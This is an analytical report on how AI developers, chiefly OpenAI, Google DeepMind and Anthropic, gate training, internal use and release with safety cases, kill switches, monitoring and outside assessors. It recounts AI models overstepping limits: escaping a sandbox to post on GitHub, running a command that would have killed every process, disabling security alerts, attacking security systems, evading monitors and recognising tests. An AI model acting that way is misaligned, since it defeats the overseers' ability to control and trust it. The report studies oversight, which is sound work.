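A model may also recognise a test and behave well only during the test. OpenAI wants developers to track how often models do this and to set blocking thresholds for it. The Forum's report, whose examples come from models of early 2025, did not yet treat deliberate underperformance as a significant risk. A decision to continue training now has to account for this risk, because good results are hard to believe when a model recognises most of its tests.

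To test containment, OpenAI recommends first analyzing the safety of the test, then using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and every service the model could access. OpenAI also wants developers to store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trust them later.

Monitoring should catch as much bad behaviour as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Urgent alerts would go to a person on call. If nobody acknowledged an alert within a set time, the affected run would pause automatically.

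According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, another member of staff would look for flaws in the finished safety case and write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and each of them could veto the run.

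Whoever writes the dissent has the job of attacking the argument, a role Kelly found missing from many older projects. A member of the training team would understand the run best but might not want to delay it, so the job probably suits someone from another team who has full access to the data.

The leaders of a run would be responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would reflect both. This would give them a personal interest in a sound safety case but also in recording few incidents, so someone else should decide what counts as one. thezvi would count any attempt by a model to misbehave, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it. Under a narrower definition, a run leader could have no recorded incidents even if the model tried to break out every week and failed each time.

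OpenAI also wants developers to pause every affected run as soon as they discover a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. According to IT之家, developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model has been used for, including generating data and grading other models. Otherwise, a developer could revert the misaligned model to an earlier checkpoint and still leave its influence in other models.

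After a serious incident, researchers would look for the cause by changing parts of the training or sampling the model's behaviour again. The company would tell affected third parties as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ended.

### What OpenAI says is now in force

In late September OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice, but by 18 November it reported that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training than after deployment, because it is less certain of a model's alignment at this stage. It also measures during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

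OpenAI had announced a more specific rule on 9 November, together with Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The September guidelines covered only RL training, but this rule can also cover evaluations and data processing. The wider scope makes sense because the July incident happened during an evaluation.

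Control Room gives each job an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If a researcher or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room denies permission, and the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the software blocks every request. The Insider reports that this last protection already covered research on frontier models and would be extended to other research within days.

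CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order to stop. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expected teams to pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If those limits still apply, a dangerous job could run for about an hour before anyone ordered a stop, and the 35 seconds would be roughly 1% of the total delay. A monitoring model can also order the stop itself, which should be much faster when the danger is obvious.

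CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, or figures on how often it has stopped a job or acted on a false alarm. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how well it works under pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, a former safety transparency lead at OpenAI, has cited an incident in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent. He argues that AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear power or aviation. OpenAI could answer part of this criticism by ordering unannounced stops during each training run and publishing how long they took.

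### Would a regulator call this a hold point?

The table compares OpenAI's arrangements with a hold point at a British nuclear site.

| Question | Nuclear hold point | OpenAI's training safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse? | ONR, a public authority | Each of several senior OpenAI leaders |
| Who sees the document? | The licensee and ONR | OpenAI's reviewers and internal oversight bodies; auditors, with enough access to check it |
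| What counts as failure? | Shortfalls that the licensee has neither resolved nor justified | A veto, an unanswered urgent alert, or a new problem that could invalidate the case |
| What happens if nobody decides? | The licensee waits | A job without an approved case may not run; an unanswered alert pauses the run |

OpenAI comes closest to the nuclear model in the last row, because under these rules silence stops a run.

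The vetoes are also an improvement on the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. But every reviewer works for the company, and the head of research may also be responsible for the run under review. In that case, the head of research's veto would add little, because that person could already stop the run. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. OpenAI says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee, which doesn't commit either body to examining a particular run before it continues.

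Outsiders see less than a nuclear regulator would. OpenAI plans to publish what it learns from serious incidents, so the public might first hear about a safety case after it has failed. OpenAI's governance framework mainly covers deployed models, so a regulator that read only that document would learn little about whether a current training run was safe. Four outside organisations have begun assessing models and safeguards during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI describing this work as "complementing our safety cases". If these organisations found a serious problem, OpenAI would still decide whether to stop the run.

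It is also unclear how much risk is too much. Wallstreetcn's account of the guidelines gives several reasons to pause a run but no level of risk at which the reviewers must refuse one. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks OpenAI treats RL as mandatory while trying to minimise incidents. He would allow RL only if the company could guarantee that the training would not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but not potentially unlimited damage.

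Heelan's standard is easier to state but probably impossible to meet for any model with access to the outside world. It is much more realistic for a model on a sealed network, where OpenAI now says frontier training should take place. A developer could apply it to containment by counting any unauthorised contact with an outside system as a failure, whether or not it did damage. The September incident would have counted as a failure, and OpenAI stopped training because of it.

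OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. This is a fair account of the technical difficulty. But six weeks after publishing the guidelines, the company announced that every agentic research job needed an approved safety case. It is unlikely to have solved the problem in that time, so it probably now uses "safety case" to mean a document it can already write, which falls short of the aspiration.

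The rule is still useful, because someone has to approve a document before an agent runs. But Control Room can only check that a job has permission, not whether the argument in its safety case is sound, so the link between a job and its safety case is compliance evidence. Several jobs may also share a safety case, and a researcher might link a new job to a case written for a weaker model or different tools. Each approved case should therefore state which models, tools and environments it covers, and Control Room could reject any job that falls outside them.

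OpenAI resumed training three days after it published the guidelines, while still putting them into practice. Anyone checking whether it followed them would start with the documents for that restart: the safety case, the dissent, the training team's reply and the names of the people who could have refused it.

### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments in August 2026. An environment is the setting in which a model practises, including its tasks, tools and scoring. OpenAI's pause that month applied to particular models, so it would have stopped low-risk training along with dangerous training. Pausing by environment lets harmless training continue, but the developer has to know which environments are dangerous. A model may find a way to misuse tools that looked harmless when engineers sorted the environments by risk, so the developer should sort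 them again whenever a checkpoint shows a jump in ability.

Google DeepMind's 2025 plans bring in senior reviewers once a model reaches an alert threshold. Corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council then review and approve a response plan, according to a rule quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the reviewers examine every frontier RL run, including those that have set off no alarm. Google DeepMind's approach saves senior people's time but depends on the alert tests catching every dangerous model.

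METR noted that early company policies called for tests during training. In 2026, OpenAI added a written argument, which named people must accept before the run continues. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may all have changed their practice since publishing their 2025 frameworks.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI said it halted training in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A News reported that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of halting as a reason for industry-wide standards. With such standards, a company that delayed a run over a failed test could expect its rivals to do the same.

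NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the international standards OpenAI has proposed would not automatically create licensing, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements. The standards would therefore not necessarily give anyone outside a company the power to refuse permission. AISI wants to help develop best practice but is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

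In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails, thezvi reports. A judge ruling on such a request would not have followed the training, so they would depend heavily on what OpenAI had written down before each decision to continue.

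## Before internal use, before release, and after

When training ends, the developer has to decide whether its own employees may use the model for real work. At OpenAI, employees can then connect a model to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家. A sealed network no longer limits what the model can reach, so the safety case has to rely more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring that can stop the model.

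### Letting employees use the model

For Astra, OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment test, which checks whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions. The company has described the timing in two ways. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), calls the test a gate "before broader internal deployment". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published six days earlier, places it "before internal use". Lehane's wording would allow a small group of employees to use the model before the test. Neither document gives a pass mark.

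OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, lists what the company's current tests check, including whether a model ignores an explicit refusal, attacks systems outside its task, hides obstacles from users or carries out unauthorised requests from other AI agents.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a review only for "high-risk" internal uses, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. The review applies to models that have reached a threshold for AI research ability or for stealth, and a governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable. At the "critical" levels of research ability, the reviewers also need a safety case. The previous version, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced that September, covered large-scale internal use instead, so the requirement now depends on a project's risk rather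 than its size.

Google DeepMind does not require this internal review just because a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop misuse by its own staff. OpenAI is stricter about cybersecurity because it also worries that the model itself might act without permission.

Under one of Google DeepMind's thresholds, a safety case could fall due after the internal use it is meant to govern has begun. A model reaches the first critical level for research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates, and nobody can observe that until employees have used the model for research. The company sets earlier alert thresholds to warn that a critical level may be close. Developers should schedule safety cases for internal use around these alert thresholds.

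*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement. The framework refers to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it, so outsiders can't tell who has the power to refuse.

By this stage, the developer has evidence it lacked during training. It can test the finished model, review what monitors flagged throughout reinforcement learning, and try the model on copies of employees' past work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

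The developer still has little experience of the model on real work that lasts for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from employees' early, limited use of a model built for such work. OpenAI told the model to post its results from a public programming contest only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them, and OpenAI's existing tests did not catch the new behaviour. The company quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

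OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI rated all the cases they missed as low severity and restored limited access. In one of those cases, the model ran a command that would have killed every process it could stop on its machine if the command had not timed out. Another reviewer might have rated that case as more severe, so the people who want the model back in use should not assign the ratings.

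OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face breach. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a test based on a known incident can't show what the next one will look like.

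Internal use therefore requires at least two decisions. The developer can first give access to a small, closely monitored group based on test results, then decide whether to extend access to the rest of the company after seeing how the model behaves in this trial. The second version of the safety case should list every incident from the trial and what the developer changed in response.

Apollo Research, one of the four organisations assessing OpenAI's models from inside, will examine four claims that also depend on evidence from different times. According to thezvi, the claims are that training did not reward covert resistance to the developers, that hard tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI could gather evidence for the first two before employees use a model, but evidence for the third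 has to come from that use.

### The system card and the release decision

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards. The card for GPT-6 Astra covers the model's hacking ability, its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat its safeguards), its alignment and the monitoring around it. It also describes how Astra handles workplace tasks, dangerous requests and users under 18. Some findings are unfavourable. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating intentions in its chain of thought, and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors.

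The card came out with the model on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release and promised the card "at launch". In the same announcement, it said a new round of simulated attacks on the safeguards was still in progress.

OpenAI's leaders presumably worked from internal reports, so the card's date does not mean that they decided without evidence. But a card published at launch comes too late for outsiders to object to the launch. Readers could judge the decision better if the card gave the dates of each test and of the approval.

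Those dates matter because developers often change a model between testing and release. In the earlier example, the developer tests its finished model in October 2027 and releases it in December. Suppose engineers train it a little more in late November because it refuses too many harmless questions. The October results on refusing dangerous requests are then out of date, although the results on what the model knows about biology probably still hold. The table gives example rules for deciding which tests to repeat.

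| Late change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| More training to reduce refusals | Refusals and jailbreaks |
| New tools, or more computation for each answer | Dangerous abilities; behaviour on long tasks |
| A looser filter | Attempts to get past the filter |
| Access for a new group of users | Estimates of misuse; checks on accounts |

A card should also identify the version and settings behind each result. Some of the hacking scores OpenAI published for Astra reflect the access it gives approved security defenders, not the model's default settings. Such scores help measure danger, but the developer also needs to test the safeguards on the version it will release.

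Developers can also release a model in steps. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities before extending access to more defenders. Google DeepMind may skip its full capability assessment for a release to a few trusted testers if its governance body accepts the risk. The testers' findings can inform the decision on wider release if the developer leaves enough time between the limited and wider releases.

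### Deadlines tied to releases or to the calendar

Ryan Greenblatt, who has doubts about safety cases, also objects to making companies disclose safety information before each release. He is mainly discussing transparency, but he thinks the question of timing applies to other safety requirements too.

His first concern is that AI companies are often in a great rush to release models. If a document can hold up a launch, managers will press staff to finish it on time, even if its quality suffers. Safety researchers will then use their time inefficiently to meet the deadline.

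He also thinks that most of the risk probably comes from models in internal use. By the time a model is released, employees have very likely been using it, and someone could have stolen it. A rule tied to release may lead people to act as if everything before release were safe. Such a rule also works poorly for models that a company never releases, which matters most when those models are far ahead of the public ones. A demanding rule could widen that gap by giving the company a reason not to release its best model.

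Greenblatt would prefer a report every quarter or, failing that, one within about a month of each release. The quarterly report could include unreleased models that are clearly more capable than the released ones and that employees have used for longer than a set period. To limit the burden, this requirement could apply only above a certain level of capability, and companies could wait a few months before publishing.

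He considered making the reports due before internal use, so that they would come before more of the risk. But he expects this would make the rush worse, get more complicated as companies' training processes do, and meet resistance from companies that don't want to reveal unreleased models.

With a regular schedule, a model may be in use for weeks before a report covers it, and in the meantime people have to rely on evidence about an earlier model. Greenblatt accepts this as long as progress is slow and continuous and the safeguards have a margin, ideally enough to cover any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next six months. He points out that the second version of Anthropic's policy worked similarly, since tests before release determined how much security a model needed even though its weights had been worth stealing since training. If progress sped up greatly,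 the margin would no longer be feasible and reports would have to be more frequent.

Anthropic's 2026 model releases are a demanding test of this proposal. The company made five releases in 111 days, on 9 June, 24 July, 1 September, 22 September and 28 September. The table shows how long after each release a quarterly report would have appeared, assuming calendar quarters.

| Release | End of quarter | Delay if published that day | Delay with 30 days to write |
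|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 30 June | 21 days | 51 days |
| 24 July | 30 September | 68 days | 98 days |
| 1 September | 30 September | 29 days | 59 days |
| 22 September | 30 September | 8 days | 38 days |
| 28 September | 30 September | 2 days | 32 days |

The September report would have covered four models. It could have compared them, described any stronger model that employees were using, and explained Anthropic's August pause of its higher-risk training environments. But it would have come out almost ten weeks after the July release, when three newer models were already out. If employees had started using the July model a month before its release, the report would have come more than three months after the risk from internal use began.

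Whether that is too late depends on the margin. If ability doubles every four months, as in some of the earlier calculations, it grows by about half in 68 days and by about three-quarters in 98. Safeguards with a six-month margin would still be adequate, since they allow for almost threefold growth, but a sudden jump might exceed that margin. Anthropic can't show that any margin is left once its tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability.

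Greenblatt's second option, reports due 30 days after each release, would have worked less well here. It would have required five documents, the last three due between 1 and 28 October, which would have brought back much of the rush he wants to avoid.

His argument is persuasive for published reports, which take time to write well, but weaker for the evidence behind a decision, because a report that arrives after the decision can't change it. A developer could complete a short internal record before each step, with the results of the planned tests, the unresolved problems and the name of the person who approved the step, and then publish a full account every quarter. Managers would still press for the internal record to be finished on time, so it should contain only what the decision requires.

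### Keeping the argument current after release

Anthropic already does part of its reporting on a schedule, with version 3.0 of its policy providing for a risk report every three to six months. The report covers the company's models together and describes what they can do, how they might cause severe harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. If reports were six months apart, all five of the releases above could have fallen between two of them. The policy also calls for new evidence when Anthropic releases a much more capable model, which reduces the problem, but Anthropic judges which models meet that description.

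Monitoring can show that a safety case is out of date before the next report is due. Google DeepMind "may" update its risk assessments and safety cases when monitoring or incidents after release produce new information, and any material update to a safety case goes back to the governance body. The word "may" lets the company decide when new data are serious enough to act on. A firmer approach would be to state the safety case's assumptions as numbers. For example, a safety case might assume at most one serious flag in every 100,000 sessions, and the developer would have to reopen the case if the rate were higher.

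Real use can show that a model behaves better or worse than it did in tests. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test.

The number of flagged incidents can fall because fewer occur or because monitors catch a smaller share of them. Suppose monitors flag 16 serious incidents a month and catch 80% of those that occur, so the true number is about 20. If a new model produces eight flags but the monitors catch only 40% of its incidents, the true number is still about 20. This is a concern with Astra, which received fewer flags than its predecessor but is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to try, so detection in ordinary use may have fallen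 much less. The developer can measure the detection rate by planting known violations and counting how many the monitors catch.

Monitoring can also fail by accident. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* describes an agent at OpenAI whose user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include the monitoring system's notifications and disabled the security alerts. A safety case that relied on those alerts would have been wrong from then on, regardless of what the release tests had found.

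A company that makes AI-based medical software can agree with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance on how it will test foreseeable changes. It does this by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the product. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method and the results meet the agreed criteria.

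Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding in brain scans and expects to retrain it for new scanners. Its plan might require each retrained version to find at least 95% of the bleeds in a set of scans kept out of training. If a new version finds 93%, the company can't release it under the plan, and it can't lower the pass mark to 92% after seeing the result.

An AI developer could use such a plan for filter updates and small amounts of extra training, which would leave reviewers more time for larger changes. The method suits medical software partly because each product has a defined purpose, so a fixed set of tests can cover most of what matters. But extra training that makes a general-purpose model more helpful might also make it more willing to exceed its permissions. The plan should therefore require a broad set of safety tests for every change, including tests that seem unrelated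 to it. Medical software also has an outside regulator, the FDA, which can reject a weak plan, whereas a company that approves its own plan can make the criteria as easy as it likes.

### When a new model needs a new safety case

Google DeepMind has one of the more explicit rules for when later versions of a model need a new assessment. A new model needs a full capability assessment before its first external release. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and the company also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run.

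This rule avoids repeating work after trivial updates, but it covers only what a model can do. It would not require a new assessment for a version that had the same abilities but had become harder to monitor, even if the safety case depended on monitoring. The shared training run also offers little reassurance, because later training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

A safer rule would require a new safety case for each new model or version unless the developer could show that every assumption in the old one still held. A new pretraining run, a new kind of tool, a failed test or a drop in monitor performance would always require a new case. Reviewers would then reconsider the whole argument and could reject it. For other changes, the developer would issue a dated revision covering the affected parts, or follow a change control plan that the reviewers had already accepted.

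A good argument for this stricter rule comes from OpenAI, which warns, according to HeadTopics, that the reasons for trusting one generation of models may not be enough to trust a more capable successor.

The main argument against it is the workload. If each of Anthropic's five releases had needed a four-week review, a single team would have had 140 days of work in 111 days. Tired reviewers might start approving copies of the previous document. Delay can also leave people using a worse model. OpenAI found Astra much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so holding back a model like that carries a safety risk of its own, though Astra's greater hacking ability adds to the risk of releasing it.

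These burdens justify a quicker review for small, predictable changes, but developers still shouldn't assume that an old safety argument covers a new model. Small changes can also add up. If five successive updates each improve a dangerous ability by 10%, none may look important, yet together they raise it by 61%. Developers should therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full review, as Google DeepMind does.

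## How to check whether the stated assurance exists

An outsider checking whether a developer produced its safety evidence in time usually has to rely on published material, such as safety frameworks, system cards, company announcements and news reports. This material can often show that evidence came late or never appeared. It is much less useful for showing that evidence came on time, because companies rarely publish the dates when they started training a model or when employees first used it.

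### A procedure in five steps

1. List each commitment the developer has made, with the trigger that makes it due.
2. Find the date of the trigger.
3. Find the date of the evidence.
4. Ask whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Ask who checked it, and on what terms.

The list should copy the developer's exact words, since a short qualification can determine whether a commitment applies. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other companies made to the White House in July 2023. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, for "all major public releases of new models within scope". A model is in scope only if it is more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, so a company could release its second-best model without this testing and without breaking the commitment.

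The companies also intended these commitments to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so a company could argue that California's law has replaced some of them. A reviewer should therefore note the version, scope and expiry of each commitment beside its trigger.

Release dates are easy to find, but a reviewer can usually only narrow the start of training or the first internal use to a range of dates. Outside testers are a good source of clues. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it had given outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. If a tester publishes the date it received a checkpoint, training must have begun by then.

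Suppose a developer promised to approve an assurance plan before starting reinforcement learning (RL), and the plan is dated 1 October. If a tester reports receiving a checkpoint from the RL stage on 20 September, a reviewer outside the company can conclude that the plan was late without knowing when RL started. If the plan were dated 1 September, the tester's report would not show whether it was on time, because RL might have begun in August. The reviewer would need evidence that RL had not started by 1 September, such as a company statement that pretraining was still under way on 5 September.

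Evidence is late if it came after the latest possible date of the trigger, and on time if it came before the earliest possible date. If it came between those dates, the reviewer should record the result as unknown and ask the company when the trigger occurred.

The reviewer should look for when the tests took place as well as when the company published the results. Archived copies help, since companies sometimes revise a document without changing its web address. News reports can also give different dates for the same event. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the state's investigative subpoena to September, while International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates it to October. Until reviewers can check the subpoena itself, they should note both dates and check whether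 the difference affects the conclusion.

The reviewer judges whether evidence supports a claim by comparing the model, settings and safeguards in the test with those in the claim. For example, a system card showing that a public chatbot refuses dangerous requests supports a claim about the public service. It is weak evidence that the same model was safe to train, because developers often test and train models without the filters that protect the public.

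Last, the reviewer should find out how independent the checkers were: who chose them, who paid them, what they were allowed to see, and whether they could publish an unwelcome result. A developer's own tests may be honest, but a reader should know when nobody else has examined them.

### Three cases

The table applies the procedure to two models from 2025 and to a promise about outside assessors from 2026.

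| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI's outside assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Google's 2023 White House commitment to publish safety reports on significant new models | None that required a sabotage report for this model | Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access |
| Start of the count | 25 March 2025, public release as an "experimental" model | 22 May 2025, release | 12 September 2026, the pledge |
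| Evidence | 16 April 2025, a short model card | 28 October 2025, a pilot sabotage risk report | 16 November 2026, agreements with four organisations |
| Delay | 22 days | 159 days | 65 days |
| Company's explanation | A card was due only when the model became generally available | The report was practice for future duties | No standards exist yet for such assessments; access should deepen |

The March release is the better trigger for the Gemini card, because members of the public could already use the model then and the risk from public use had begun. The explanation a Google product leader gave TechCrunch for the missing card would instead make the trigger general availability, on 17 June 2025, and the card would then count as 62 days early rather than late. The first card also did not mention Google's own Frontier Safety Framework, so readers could not tell from it whether the model had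 come near any of the framework's thresholds. Google published a longer version at the end of April.

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4 on the day of release and a sabotage report 159 days later. The sabotage report considered whether the model might deliberately undermine the people using it, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. The delay did not break a promise. Anthropic's policy at the time required a written argument about the risk of misalignment only once a model reached a certain level of research ability. Anthropic judged that Opus 4 had not reached that level, and wrote the report as a rehearsal.

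By the time the report came out, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders could not use the report to question the decision to release Opus 4, or to protect themselves during the model's first five months of public use. However, the report does better on the last step of the procedure than most system cards published on time, because METR reviewed it, broadly agreed with the conclusion, and published its disagreements with parts of the argument.

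For OpenAI's assessors, the terms of the agreements matter more than the delay, because they determine whether OpenAI delivered what Altman had pledged. Two months is not long to negotiate access to a company's most sensitive systems.

### Four kinds of gap

A reviewer who finds a gap should say which kind it is, because each calls for a different question to the company.

Evidence is late if it appeared after the event that should have triggered it, as the Gemini card did if the March release is the trigger. It then matters what the company decided in the meantime and whether the decision-makers had an internal version. If they did, the public lost the chance to object, but the decision may have been sound.

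Evidence is missing when a commitment required it and the developer did not publish it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and explained to TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. This is a reasonable defence under the White House commitments, which cover only models more powerful than the existing frontier. A reviewer should still ask who decided that the model fell outside the commitments, and whether they recorded the reason before the release.

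Evidence can also arrive on time but fail to support the claim, as it did in the Nimrod's safety case. A reviewer who checks only dates will miss this fault, and finding it takes technical knowledge.

Finally, a company may change a commitment before it applies. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of its main risks. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the version of 15 April 2025 dropped it. When OpenAI released o3 the next day, it no longer had to rate the model for persuasion, as the old version would have required. The company said it would deal with the risk through its terms of use, including limits on political campaigning, and by watching for misuse after release.

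That may be a sensible way to handle political manipulation, which is hard to measure in a laboratory. But a reviewer who compared o3 only with the framework in force on its release date would find nothing wrong. To detect such a change, the reviewer has to compare each release with both the version in force when training probably began and the version in force at release. The same comparison would reveal that Anthropic changed its security standard shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.

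### What the scorecards measure

Several groups have tried to score companies systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on it.

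The scores reflect what companies have disclosed, so a company with excellent security that it never describes in public would score zero, below one with mediocre security and a detailed blog post. Companies have some good reasons not to disclose how they protect their weights, so the 17% is weak evidence that the weights were exposed. A high score can also mislead readers who take it as a sign of safe conduct. OpenAI scored highest, but about a year after the study appeared, its agents broke into Hugging Face. The study had not claimed to predict such failures.

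In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gives each company letter grades in several areas. The highest overall grade was a C+ in both the July and December 2025 editions. The institute also uses a questionnaire to give the panel information not available in public documents. In its answers, for instance, OpenAI named the American and British AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as external testers, and said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant".

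An answer like this helps establish who checked the evidence, but the company wrote it, and it leaves out how long the testers had and whether their findings changed anything. The list of testers could be long even if the tests were very short, like those the Financial Times reported that year.

In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already found among the 12 frameworks. The scores measure the quality of the plans, not whether companies follow them.

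All three projects grade documents, and their grades can't show what a company did on a particular day. The projects could still track timeliness with little effort. For every major release, a scorecard could list the release date, the system card's date, the test dates if the card gives them, and the version of the safety framework that applied. Over a year or two, readers could see which companies publish on time and which dates they consistently leave out.

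### The embedded assessors at OpenAI

Someone independent has to examine internal records to find out whether a company's conduct matches its documents. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle would give the developer time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it needs a time limit. Otherwise, a developer could keep postponing an embarrassing report by leaving the repair unfinished.

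On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations and set out protocols for matters such as dispute resolution, conversations with employees and publication. The terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines and may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers; selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports, after redaction of confidential information |
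| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Lessons and findings as the work progresses; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run; checkpoints, records of the model's actions and monitoring records | Findings, after redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; a handful of models, their unedited chains of thought, selected tests and safety case documents | A report limited to released models, after redaction |

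Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the most detailed conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes a six-week project due to start in early December. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any access beyond what the agreement gives, but Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

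Limiting publication to released models matters most for timing. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's employees can use, but it cannot publish those results. If Transluce found in December that this model deceives its users, it could tell the board committee, which might act. The public would learn nothing about that model from Transluce's report and would have to judge OpenAI by models it had already released.

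*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announces that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

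An assessor's right to report being refused access is valuable because, under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, a reader cannot tell whether the assessor found no problems or was not allowed to look. If the assessor can report refusals, the reader at least learns which questions remain open and can mark them as unknown when working through the five steps.

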